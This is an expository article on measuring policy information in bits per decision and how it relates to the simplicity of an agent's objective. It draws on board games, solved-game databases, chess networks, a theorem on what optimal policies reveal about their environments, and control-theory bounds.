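# Simple objectives that need information-rich policies, elaborate objectives that need almost none, and what this says about an agent's goal

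## What are policy information and the simplicity of an objective?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its situation and acts, usually many times over. Its policy is the rule that links situations to actions. Its objective, or goal, is what its behaviour aims at, or the standard by which someone else scores that behaviour. Policy information measures how strongly the actions depend on the situation, in bits per decision. A machine that stamps every letter on a conveyor belt has zero policy information because it does the same thing to each one. A machine that sorts the letters by postcode into a few dozen bins may need four or five bits per letter.

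An agent whose actions hardly vary with its situation can still have a complicated goal, so low policy information does not show that a goal is simple. If it did, people who study trained AI systems could use a record of a system's inputs and actions to learn about its goal, which they cannot record in the same way. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the behaviour scores well, and the goal is not written down in any of them. Policy information can be estimated from inputs and actions alone. For example, *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, a study of people, estimates it from the stimuli each subject saw and the keys they pressed.

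### Bits per decision

A household thermostat has two actions, running the heater and leaving it off. The state is the situation it responds to, which here is whether the room is cold or warm. A policy gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action. "Run when cold, off when warm" is a policy, and so are "always run" and tossing a coin every minute to decide. A reward function is an objective in numerical form. One reward function for the thermostat gives one point for every minute in which the heater runs in a cold room or stays off in a warm one, and nothing for any other minute. A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher, and the only optimal policy here is "run when cold, off when warm".

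The measure itself comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Entropy, written H(A), is the uncertainty about the agent's next action for an observer who cannot see the state:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of all decisions in which the agent takes action a. Two equally frequent actions give 1 bit, and an action that never varies gives 0. The conditional entropy H(A|S) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer does see the state. Policy information is the drop from the first to the second, which Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, define as the mutual information of two variables:

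I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, explain the subtraction with a blindfolded agent. If a policy prescribes the same action in four states out of five, the blindfolded agent does best to pick that action with probability 0.8. Without the blindfold, it has no uncertainty about which action to take. If the five states are equally frequent and the fifth requires one other action, removing the blindfold eliminates 0.72 bits of uncertainty, which is the amount of information the agent takes in per decision.

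For the thermostat, suppose first that the room is cold half the time. The heater then runs half the time, H(A) is 1 bit, and nothing remains uncertain to an observer who can see the temperature. Policy information is 1 bit. Now suppose the room is cold only one minute in ten:

I(S;A) = 0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

The device, its policy and its objective are the same as before, and only the weather has changed. The two terms also show how much information each kind of minute requires. A cold minute calls for the rare action and requires 3.3 bits, while a warm minute requires 0.15. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, use these state-by-state amounts to model reaction time. Their model predicts a longer delay the further the right response departs from the agent's habitual mix of actions.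 The "policy complexity" in their title is the name that Samuel Gershman and other cognitive scientists give to I(S;A).

The thermostat's policy is deterministic, meaning it assigns a single action to each state. For any such policy, H(A|S) is zero, so I(S;A) equals H(A). Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) relied on this in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* when they tested deterministic versions of their trained agents and used the entropy of the actions to measure the mutual information.

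Policy information is zero whenever the action doesn't depend on the state. This is true of a thermostat that always runs the heater, and also of the coin-tossing thermostat. Its H(A) is one bit, but knowing the temperature doesn't help predict the coin, so H(A|S) is also one bit and the difference is zero. Even erratic behaviour can therefore have no policy information. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) compares state-independent behaviour to walking on a fixed compass bearing, which requires no information about the current location. When the action depends only partly on the state, policy information lies between zero and H(A). For example, a thermostat that picks the right action nine times in ten, in a room that is cold half the time, has a policy information of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

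Policy information cannot exceed H(A), which is at most log₂ of the number of actions and reaches that maximum when all actions are equally frequent. A thermostat with two actions therefore has at most 1 bit of policy information, however complicated the building is. Because mutual information is symmetric, I(S;A) also cannot exceed H(S), the entropy of the state.

Physically, the bits are what a wire would have to carry if the thermometer were in one building and the heater in another. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* notes that, by a theorem of Shannon's, mutual information is the smallest average number of bits that such a link must carry. An average of 0.47 bits per decision is possible because one message can encode many readings.

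The measured value depends on which state variable one logs and on how often each state occurs. The same thermostat yields a different number if one records the hour instead of the temperature, or if the house is in a warmer town. Wu and Sims weight each state by how often the policy itself visits it, while earlier work, according to van Dijk and Polani, usually assumed that all states were equally frequent.

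Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the mutual information between observation and action for a fixed rule, an evolved neural network, and a learner that stores its values in a table. They conclude that, for a learned policy, a measurement from a single run describes only that run, not the learning algorithm.

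### From policies to objectives: required information

The bits so far describe a policy. Giving an objective a number requires considering all the policies that are optimal for it, and these can use different amounts of information. *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, by Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues, gives a small example with two equally frequent states and two actions. In the first state only action 1 is optimal; in the second, both actions are equally good. An agent that always takes action 2 in the second state uses 1 bit per decision. One that splits its choices evenly there uses 0.31 bits, and one that takes action 1 in both states uses none. All three collect the full reward.

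The information that the first two agents use is therefore information that the task does not call for. Polani and colleagues remove it by taking a minimum:

required information = the smallest I(S;A) among all policies that take only optimal actions

They call this quantity "relevant information", though "required information" is a plainer name. It is zero if a single action is best in every state, and it reaches H(S) if every state needs a different action, because the agent then has to tell every state from every other. Van Dijk and Polani describe it as an invariant of the task and environment together. An agent whose sensors or internal bandwidth carry less information than this cannot perform optimally, whatever its design.

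In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues published the information bottleneck, a method for extracting from one variable only the information relevant to a second. Two years later Polani, Martinetz and Kim, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for the Quantification of Relevance*, proposed a Shannon-type measure of the information relevant to an agent. Their measure treated tied actions as equally likely, so it would give 0.31 bits in the example above. The paper on persistence and progeny introduced the minimum in 2006. Tishby and Polani later extended the measurement from single decisions to future sequences of states and actions.

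The 2006 paper also computes a case that is less of a toy. A colony of cells has to reach a critical size in order to reproduce. At each step it stakes some number of its cells on growth, and the stake doubles with a probability below one half and otherwise dies. The state is the colony's size, which ranges over about a hundred values, and the action is the size of the stake. When the cells held back suffer no losses, the required information comes to about 3.70 bits per decision, against the 6.6 bits or so that it would take to report the exact size of the colony if all sizes were equally frequent. The objective is just to reach the critical size. (Strict optimality counts even a trivial loss of reward as a failure, and an agent content with slightly less can often manage on fewer bits.)

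### The length of an objective

When people call a goal simple, they usually mean something like "quick to state". Description length makes this precise. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest description of an object in some fixed language. An objective is simple if its description length is small and elaborate if it is large.

How simple an objective is depends on the language used to describe it. In a programming language that already has variables for "room is cold" and "heater is running", the thermostat's reward function takes one line. If the language's only input is the voltage across a temperature sensor, the same function also needs a conversion formula and a threshold. "Win at chess" takes three words in English because English speakers have learned the rules elsewhere, but a program that scores chess games has to contain them.

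A standard theorem limits how much description length depends on the choice of programming language. Between any two general-purpose languages, description lengths differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters for very long objects. For objectives a few hundred bits long, however, it can be larger than the lengths being compared, so the simpler of two goals in one language can be the more elaborate one in another. Any claim that a goal is simple is therefore relative to a language.

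Description length is also much harder to measure than policy information. No general procedure finds the shortest description of an arbitrary object, so any known description gives only an upper limit on the shortest length. Papadopoulos and Psannis leave this family of measures out of their comparison partly because, unlike mutual information, it has no estimator that works from samples. Even finding an upper limit requires having the objective to describe, and people who study trained systems don't have it.

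### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

A policy has a description length. Suppose a device has two actions, on and off, and a million equally frequent states. Its policy is then a table with a million entries. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, count mⁿ deterministic policies for n states and m actions, so it takes n log₂ m bits to specify one. For this device, that is a million bits. Some tables follow a pattern and have a far shorter description, but fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than a million bits.

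The figures for four such tables, calculated from the definitions above, show that the size of the whole mapping is only loosely related to the bits per decision.

| Policy over a million equally frequent states | Bits per decision | Bits to write down the whole mapping |
|---|---|---|
| On in every state | 0 | a handful |
| On in even-numbered states, off in odd ones | 1 | one short line |
| On in 1,000 states picked at random, off elsewhere | 0.011 | about 11,400 |
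| On or off by a separate coin toss for each state | about 1 | about 1,000,000 |

The even-odd rule and the random table have practically the same policy information, although one fits on a line and the other would fill a long book. The device that is off almost everywhere has a near-constant policy, meaning that it takes the same action in almost every state, so its policy information is close to zero. Yet its mapping takes thousands of bits to write down, because the description must list the thousand exceptions. So even before we consider the goal, a low number of bits per decision does not guarantee a short policy.

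The per-decision figure also leaves out regularity over time. Saanum and colleagues point to paths that repeat "up, right, up, right". Counted one action at a time, such a path looks as varied as a series of coin tosses, but the whole sequence compresses to almost nothing.

The length of an objective is separate from the amount of information in its optimal policy. For example, an agent might pass once through every room of a building with a million rooms, each with two doors and a prize behind the one selected by a coin toss. "One point per prize" is a very short objective, but its only optimal policy is a random table, with about 1 bit per decision and a million bits for the whole mapping. With the prizes removed, the agent could instead get a point whenever it opens the door that a printed list gives for that room. If the list happens to match the old positions of the prizes, the optimal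 policy is the same table, with the same two figures, but the objective now has to include the list, which takes a million bits.

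## Why does winning a board game require so much information about the position?

The policy for the building with a million rooms has to be long because coin tosses decided where the prizes went. Board games contain no such random facts. The rules of checkers fit on a page and the objective is simply to win, yet a good player's move depends heavily on the position. A game small enough to solve completely shows why.

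### The take-away game

Two players take turns removing between 1 and k chips from a heap of n, and whoever takes the last chip wins. Ferguson works through the version with 21 chips and k = 3 in the lecture notes *Game Theory*, starting from the end. A player who faces one, two or three chips takes them all and wins. A player who faces four must leave one, two or three, and so loses. With five, six or seven chips, a player can win by leaving four. A player who faces eight must leave five, six or seven, and so loses. The pattern repeats, so the aim is always to leave a multiple of four. From 21 chips, the only winning move is to take one.

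For other values of k, the aim is to leave a multiple of k + 1. If the opponent then takes j objects, taking k + 1 − j in reply brings the heap down to the next multiple, and the last multiple is zero. The winning move is therefore the remainder when n is divided by k + 1:

a = n mod (k + 1)

When the remainder is zero, every move loses to a perfect opponent.

The reward function for this game gives one point for taking the last object and nothing otherwise. We can calculate the information it requires by assuming a perfect opponent and a heap that is equally likely to have any size from 1 to some multiple of k + 1. Dividing the heap size by k + 1 then leaves each remainder from 0 to k with probability 1/(k + 1). Each remainder from 1 to k requires a different move. When the remainder is 0, all moves score the same, so the player can make any of them.

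Let p(a) be the share of all decisions in which the player takes a objects. As with the thermostat's cold minutes, a position that forces the move a costs log₂(1/p(a)) bits. In a lost position the player can draw the move at random from some distribution q, and the cost is

Σ q(a) log₂(q(a)/p(a))

This is never negative, and it is zero when q equals p. In that case the player makes each move as often in lost positions as overall, so an observer who learns that the position is lost learns nothing about the next move.

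The k forced positions together contribute the sum of log₂(1/p(a)) over all k moves, divided by k + 1. That sum is smallest when all moves are equally frequent, with p(a) = 1/k. Drawing uniformly in the lost positions produces exactly these frequencies and also brings the cost of the lost positions down to zero, so no optimal policy can do better:

required information = k/(k + 1) × log₂ k

A player who handles lost positions differently uses more information. With k = 3, a player who always takes one chip from a lost position takes one chip in half of all decisions, two in a quarter, and three in a quarter. That policy uses 1.5 bits per move instead of 1.19, and wins no more often against a perfect opponent.

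| Most objects a player may take (k) | Ceiling, log₂ k (bits) | Required information (bits per move) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.19 |
| 7 | 2.81 | 2.46 |
| 15 | 3.91 | 3.66 |

The objective is the same in every row, and only one number in the rules changes. With k = 1, the players have no choices to make, so the winner depends only on whether the heap is odd or even.

Changing the objective can have much less effect. Ferguson gives an exercise on the reversed game, in which whoever takes the last object loses. The player wants to leave one more than a multiple of k + 1, so the winning move is to take (n − 1) mod (k + 1) objects. The formula for the required information stays the same, apart from a small correction for the heap of one, where the player has no choice, so a player trying to take the last object and one trying to avoid it need almost the same number of bits.

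The figures depend on which heaps come up. Suppose k = 3, the heap starts at 20 and the opponent moves first. If the opponent always takes one chip, the player meets heaps of 19, 15, 11, 7 and 3, takes three chips every time, and uses no information about the heap. If the opponent takes one, two or three chips with equal probability, the player's three possible replies are also equally likely, and the player uses 1.58 bits per move. This is more than the 1.19 in the table because the player never meets a lost position, where choosing a move would require no information.

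### How a position gets its value

The reward function of the take-away game gives no points for leaving eight chips rather than seven. Those positions get their different values from what the rules allow each player to do next. Backward induction is the procedure that works these values out, and Ferguson states it for any game of this type in which play must end and the last player to move wins:

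1. Label every finished position as lost for the player who has to move.
2. Label as won every position from which some move leads to a position labelled lost.
3. Label as lost every position from which all moves lead to positions labelled won.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new labels appear.

Only step 1 uses the objective, and the later steps use the rules. Changing the rules can therefore change the whole pattern without changing step 1. Ferguson finds that if players may take one, three or four chips instead of one, two or three, the lost heaps are those that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by seven. The pattern now repeats every seven chips instead of every four. Some heaps also have two winning moves, such as a heap of ten, where a player can win by taking one or three chips. A calculation like the earlier one gives a required information of about 0.98 bits per move for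 large heaps, although the player still has three possible moves.

Even if the rules count as part of the objective, since winning can't be defined without them, the objective can stay short while the required information grows. For example, the number 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 takes only a few symbols to write, but with k set to that number, a perfect player needs almost exactly 100 bits per move.

### Games with a short winning rule, and Chomp

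Perfect play in the take-away game can need a great deal of information per move, but the strategy fits on one line. From a heap of n, a player who may take up to k objects takes n mod (k + 1), or any allowed number if that is zero. The rule is equally long for a heap of twenty and a heap of a million. The even-odd rule, one of the million-state policies, is likewise short despite the number of states.

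Nim also has a short winning rule, though a much less obvious one. Players take turns removing one or more objects from any one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. The rule, which Charles Bouton published in 1902, is to write the pile sizes in binary and move so that every column has an even number of ones. For piles of 13, 12 and 8, one winning move, given by Ferguson, is to take nine objects from the largest pile. Backward induction would find that move too, but only after labeling many other positions, while the rule uses only the current one.

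Nobody has found such a rule for Chomp. The board is a rectangular bar of chocolate with a poisoned square in one corner. On each turn, a player chooses a square and eats it along with every square at least as far from the poisoned corner in both directions. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

In Chomp, the opening player can win on any bar larger than a single square. The game always ends and has no draws, so one player must have a winning strategy. Suppose the opponent has it. Then the opponent has a winning reply even when the opening player eats only the square farthest from the poison. But that reply removes a block that would have included the far square anyway, so the opening player could have made the same bite at the start and reached the same winning position. This contradicts the assumption, so the opening player has the winning strategy.

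The proof does not identify the winning bite. It is easy to find for a few shapes, as *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* (2026) recounts. On a bar one square wide, the player eats everything except the poison. On a square bar, the player eats the square diagonally next to the poison and everything beyond it, which leaves two equal arms, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. On a bar two squares wide, the player always leaves one row one square longer than the other. With three rows the game is much harder, and *Combinatorial Games with a Pass* (2012) called it one of the simplest unsolved combinatorial games.

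Progress since then has been on how many winning bites there are, and it has not produced a general formula for finding them. *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp* (2026) proves that every three-row bar has exactly one winning opening. Larger bars can have more. According to *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), Thompson found two on the 8 × 10 bar, and a computer search has now found three on the 10 × 42 bar. The same paper describes computation as the only known way to find winning moves.

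Chomp's winning policy has a short description even without a formula. A short program that contains the rules of Chomp and the four steps of backward induction plays every bar perfectly, given enough time and memory. Nobody has found a shortcut through that computation like the one known for Nim, and one may not exist.

### What perfect play takes to store or compute

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch et al., 2007) defines three degrees of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play but have no strategy for achieving it, as with large Chomp bars. It is weakly solved if we know the result and have a strategy that achieves it from the starting position, and strongly solved if we know the result for every position that can arise.

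In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. Two researchers independently worked out in 1988 that the opening player can force a win, but for decades a strong solution, which gives the result of every position, looked too large to build. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) reports building one in 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory. The solution takes up 89.6 GB and stores sets of positions as binary decision diagrams, which are networks of yes-or-no questions about the board that reuse shared parts. It records only whether each position is a win, draw or loss, so a player finds a good move by looking up the position that each legal move leads to.

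A Connect Four player chooses among at most seven columns, so no policy can use more than log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits per move. The table is far larger because it has to cover every position that can arise.

Part of the table also serves only to save time. With the table, Böck's search program took 9.2 seconds to confirm that the first player wins in 41 moves, counting both sides' moves, by starting in the centre. Without it, the program took 128 seconds. About two minutes of search can therefore replace most of those gigabytes, at least for that question.

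Checkers took far longer to solve. Schaeffer and colleagues worked on it on and off from 1989, at one point running more than 200 processors at once. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. They used backward induction to find the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion positions, and compressed the results into 237 GB. They then searched forward from the start until every line needed for the proof reached a position in that database, which took roughly 10¹⁴ steps. They found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

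This is only a weak solution. A full table would need 5 × 10²⁰ entries, and even excellent compression might leave it at an estimated 10¹⁸ bytes. The existing database stores an average of 154 positions per byte, or about 0.05 bits per position. Recording one of three possible results could take up to 1.58 bits per position, so the results must follow strong patterns. The database is large because it covers so many positions.

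Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, and nobody has solved the game. A full game begins with 32 pieces. Programmers have built complete tables for endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and these fill more than ten terabytes even when compressed.

The bits per move are modest here too. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) gives roughly 30 legal moves for an average position. Telling someone who is looking at the board which of 30 moves to play takes at most log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits. The policy information I(S;A) can be somewhat higher, because a move also carries some information about which moves were legal. The standard notation for chess programs has 1,968 possible moves, so I(S;A) is at most log₂ 1,968 = 10.9 bits.

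Chess may require far less information than this ceiling, and nobody knows how much less. If the objective counts only wins, draws and losses, any move that preserves the best achievable result is optimal. In a safely drawn position, most legal moves could be optimal.

Theorems about larger boards show how hard perfect play is to compute. The ordinary 8 × 8 board has finitely many positions, which one enormous table could cover, so theorists study versions of the games on n × n boards. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson then proved the same for Go, under one common form of its rule against repetition, and for checkers. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows at most exponentially with the size of the input, and a complete problem is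 at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Some problems in EXPTIME provably need exponential time, so no method can work out the winner from every position on an n × n board in time that grows only as a fixed power of n.

These theorems apply to the hardest positions as the board grows. They don't show that the 8 × 8 game or its opening position is hard, and they don't cover play that is strong but imperfect. They also don't settle whether a different circuit of moderate size for each board size could play perfectly. The number of bits needed to specify a move grows only slowly with the size of the board. On an n × n board, naming the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to takes about 4 log₂ n bits, which is 12 bits for 8 × 8 and 24 for 64 × 64.

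### Chess networks that do not search

Chess programs traditionally choose moves by searching through possible continuations and judging the positions they lead to. In effect, the program does a partial backward induction afresh at every move. A neural network can instead learn to pick a move directly from the position, so that its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, store the results of many earlier searches.

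Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single unparallelised copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. The largest network they trained on these estimates had 270 million parameters. It rates each legal move and plays the one with the highest rating, without examining the opponent's replies.

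In a tournament among programs, this network reached an Elo rating of 2299. The version of Stockfish that supplied its training data scored 2711 in the same tournament. With a lead of about 400 points, Stockfish would be expected to take about ten points for every one the network took. Memorization can't explain the network's strength, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

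Against humans in fast games on Lichess, the same network reached a rating of 2895, which its developers called grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) argues that the evidence doesn't justify that label. Ratings depend on the pool of opponents, online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and none of these networks has been evaluated at the slow time controls of classical chess.

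Newer networks are stronger, but not by much. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with search. The network was rated 2374 when it chose a move in a single pass and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move, compared with 2299 for the network of Ruoss and colleagues on the same scale. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up less than 400 MB, a small fraction of the size of the checkers database, though it plays far from perfectly.

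Miłosz and colleagues trained this network further through self-play without search. Their best version gained 16.6 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8.3. They warn that even this gain is partly due to selection, because it was the best result from many configurations.

Adding search makes a much larger difference. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* also compares results with and without search for Leela and for AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned by playing itself. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a newer network and a much deeper search.

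| Network | Elo without search | Elo with search | Searches per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues | 1777 | 2470 | 400 |
| Leela Chess Zero, in the same tests | 2292 | 2858 | 400 |
| The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 1658 | 3251 | 100,000 |

The rating in the last row comes from a different pool of opponents, so only the gaps are comparable with the rows above. In that row, search adds 1,593 points, but the final tenfold increase in search added only 137.

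The errors of a network without search also show where its difficulties lie. Miłosz and colleagues gave the Chessformer network positions in which the player to move can force checkmate in a known number of moves. It solved 99.9% of the positions with mate in one, 92.6% with mate in three and 58.0% with mate in five. A longer solution offers more chances to go wrong, since every move has to preserve the forced mate. But a network that got each move right as often as it does in mate-in-one positions would still solve more than 99% of the five-move problems. The objective is checkmate throughout, and the right move becomes harder to find as more of the game lies between that move and the end. (Networks of this kind may do some looking ahead internally, but evidently not enough to close the gap.)

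Search can make a program stronger without increasing its policy information. A network chooses from the same 1,968 moves with or without search, so its policy information can't exceed 10.9 bits per decision in either case. A program that always picked the worst legal move could have as much policy information per decision as a champion.

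## Where does the information come from, if not from the objective?

The whole objective in checkers, chess and the take-away game is to win, so the information in good play must come from somewhere else. Most of it comes from the environment, meaning everything that determines which state follows an action, including the rules of a game, the layout of a building and the habits of an opponent. Fixed facts about the environment, such as which door hides the prize in each of a million rooms, determine what the table linking states to actions must contain, while the bits per decision come from the changing state.

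### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

Harwood and colleagues calculated how much an observer learns about an environment by seeing the optimal policy for it. The environment has n states and m actions, and for each state and action a list of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving to each state next. The reward function attaches points to states. The observer knows the reward function but not the transition probabilities, and treats every possible set of them as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. On seeing the optimal policy, the observer can rule out every environment in which some other policy would do better. The information gained is

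I(environment; policy) = n log₂ m

With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 2,000 bits. The figure is the same for every reward function that is not constant. A reward of one point in a single state and nothing elsewhere gives 2,000 bits, and so does a table of 1,000 random numbers. It also makes no difference whether the agent adds up its reward over a fixed number of steps, averages it over an unlimited time, or gives less weight to later rewards. (An observer who knows nothing about the environment therefore can't use the policy to tell one such reward from another.)

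The proof works by swapping actions. Suppose an agent can press one of four buttons in each state. One policy presses button 1 everywhere, and another presses button 3 in state 7 and button 1 everywhere else. In any environment where "button 1 everywhere" is best, we can swap the effects of buttons 1 and 3 in state 7. The policy with the exception then produces exactly the movements between states that "button 1 everywhere" produced before. Since the reward depends only on those movements, the policy with the exception is now best.

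The same trick works for any two policies if we swap the effects of their actions in every state where they differ. A swap only reorders the transition probabilities, so it turns a set of environments into another set of the same volume, and repeating the swap restores the original set. Each of the mⁿ deterministic policies is therefore best in an equal share of the environments. Learning which policy is best narrows the environments to 1/mⁿ of the total, which provides log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information.

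Ties between policies could make this count wrong, but Harwood and colleagues show that they are too rare to affect it. They treat the difference in total reward between two policies as a function of the transition probabilities. This function is real analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so the policies tie either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. To exclude the first possibility, they construct an environment in which one policy beats the other. In a state where the two policies differ, one policy's action leads directly to the state with the highest reward, and all other transitions are uniformly random.

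The Causal Incentives Working Group had earlier extracted an approximate model of the environment from agents that could pursue many different goals on request. Harwood and colleagues need an agent with only one goal, and they extract much less. An environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions has nearly four million independent transition probabilities, each a real number, and the policy gives 2,000 bits of information about all of them combined.

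### Information about the environment and bits per decision

The 2,000 bits measure how much an observer learns about the environment from the whole table of optimal actions, whereas policy information, I(S;A), measures how much a single action depends on the current state. The policy "button 1 everywhere" has an I(S;A) of zero, but an observer who learns that it is optimal still gains 2,000 bits, because this rules out as many environments as it would for any of the other 4¹⁰⁰⁰ policies in the count.

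A uniform prior makes all 4¹⁰⁰⁰ tables equally likely, so such a policy is very rarely optimal. A typical optimal policy looks like 1,000 rolls of a four-sided die. If the agent visits all states about equally often, I(S;A) is just under the four-action maximum of 2 bits per decision. Both quantities are then large, but this depends on the prior.

A uniform prior describes a strange world in which every action moves the agent almost at random. With 1,000 states, the most likely next state after any given action has an average probability of only about 0.75%. In each state, the optimal policy picks the action that happens to favour reward the most. If the reward marks a single state, an agent that always takes the same action spends about 0.1% of its time there, and an optimal agent spends about 0.21%. If the reward is a table of random numbers between 0 and 1, the same two agents average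 about 0.50 and 0.51 per step. The optimal policy carries 2,000 bits about the environment in both cases, even though those bits improve its reward by only 2% in the second.

Ordinary environments are much more regular. Imagine a building of 1,000 rooms, each with four doors and four buttons that open them. The observer has the floor plan and knows which door is best in every room, but doesn't know which button opens which door. If an electrician wired each room separately at random, knowing the best button in one room doesn't help predict the best button in another, and the observer learns 2 bits per room from the optimal policy, or 2,000 bits for the building. If the electrician used the same wiring in every room, there are only 24 possible wirings, so the observer learns at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits from the whole policy, although the building and the objective haven't changed. The bits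 per decision may be the same as before, since the agent still has to press different buttons in different rooms.

Harwood and colleagues prove a more general version of their theorem that covers the first electrician but not the second. The figure of n log₂ m is exact for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabeled separately in each state, provided that ties are negligible. For every other prior, it is an upper bound. The physical world is closer to the consistent wiring, because pushing an object has much the same effect in one room as in the next. An observer who already knows such regularities will usually learn far less than n log₂ m bits from a policy.

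The theorem also assumes that the agent is exactly optimal, has no memory, sees the full state and never randomises, and that its reward depends only on states. If the reward instead gives a point only for each press of button 1, always pressing button 1 is optimal in every environment, so the observer learns nothing about the environment from the policy.

### The bits it takes to keep a system steady

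Control theory offers results about the bits that an agent uses in each decision. One is W. Ross Ashby's 1956 law of requisite variety, which counts how many different responses an agent needs. Suppose someone turns a dial to one of 16 positions, and an agent has to bring it back to zero with a single turn. If the agent has only four turns to choose from, it must use at least one of them for four or more starting positions. That turn takes each of those positions to a different final position, so at least four final positions remain possible. In general, R responses can reduce D disturbances to no fewer than D/R outcomes. To bring the dial back to zero every time, the agent needs a different turn for each of the 16 positions.

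Having 16 turns available is not enough if the agent chooses among them blindly. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, derived a limit on what an agent can achieve with a given amount of information about the state:

ΔH ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH is the entropy that one action removes from the system. X is the state before the action and C is the state of the controller, which selects the action, so I(X;C) is the policy information in different notation. ΔH_open is the most entropy that an action could remove under open-loop control, where the controller chooses the action without observing the state.

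If all 16 positions of the dial are equally likely, its entropy is 4 bits. A turn chosen blindly leaves all 16 equally likely, so ΔH_open is zero, and an agent that always brings the dial to zero must use 4 bits of information about its position. If we add a lever that returns the dial to zero from any position, an agent can pull it without looking. ΔH_open then rises to 4 bits and the agent needs no information about the position, even though the objective is the same.

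An agent that always turns the dial to seven removes the same 4 bits of entropy, and uses the same amount of information, as one that always turns it to zero. The bound concerns how tightly an agent controls the final position, whichever position that is.

Entropy is only a rough stand-in for success, and the bound applies to a single action. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to convex cost functions, which include the squared distance from a target. A separate result from control theory, the data-rate theorem, covers systems that need repeated correction.

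Consider a quantity x that grows by a factor a at every step, while small random disturbances z push it around. The agent applies a correction u:

next x = a·x + z − u

The objective is to stop x from growing without limit. Suppose x has settled into a steady pattern, so that an observer is equally uncertain about it at every step. Multiplying x by a stretches its distribution and adds log₂ a bits of uncertainty, and the disturbances can only add more. A correction that ignores x can't remove any of this uncertainty, because it only shifts the distribution. The correction must depend on x enough to remove at least log₂ a bits, and it cannot remove more than I(S;A). So the agent needs at least log₂ a bits of information about x per step, which is 1 bit when a = 2 and 4 bits when a = 16.

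A simple controller comes close to this limit. Let a be 2 and let each disturbance be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The agent divides the range from −3 to 3 into three equal parts and applies a correction of −4, 0 or 4 depending on which part x is in. If x is 2.5, it doubles to 5, the correction brings it to 1, and the disturbance leaves it somewhere between 0 and 2. By the same arithmetic, x never leaves the range from −3 to 3. In the long run, x is in the middle part half the time and in each outer part a quarter of the time, so the policy information is 1.5 bits. For a larger whole number a, the same design needs a + 1 corrections and uses log₂ a + 1/a bits.

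| Growth per step (a) | Lower limit, log₂ a (bits) | Corrections in this design | Policy information (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 16 | 4 | 17 | 4.06 |

If a is one half, x shrinks on its own and stays between −2 and 2 even if the agent does nothing, so the policy needs zero bits. The objective is the same in all these cases.

The number of corrections in the table is also the minimum number of different messages that a sensor must be able to send to the controller at each step. With only two messages at a = 2, the controller can halve its range of uncertainty, but the doubling cancels this exactly, and the disturbances then widen the range at every step. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the minimum is the whole-number part of a, plus one, even when disturbances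 have no maximum size. A fixed division of the range fails in that case, because a huge disturbance eventually throws x far outside it. Their controller regularly uses a message just to check whether x is still in range. If it isn't, the controller applies no correction and searches ever larger intervals until it finds x.

Kostina and colleagues, citing earlier work by Nair and Evans, report that an average of about log₂ a bits is enough if the number of messages can vary from step to step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general formula for linear systems, including those with several variables. It adds up the logarithms of the growth factors for all the unstable directions, while directions in which the system settles down by itself add nothing.

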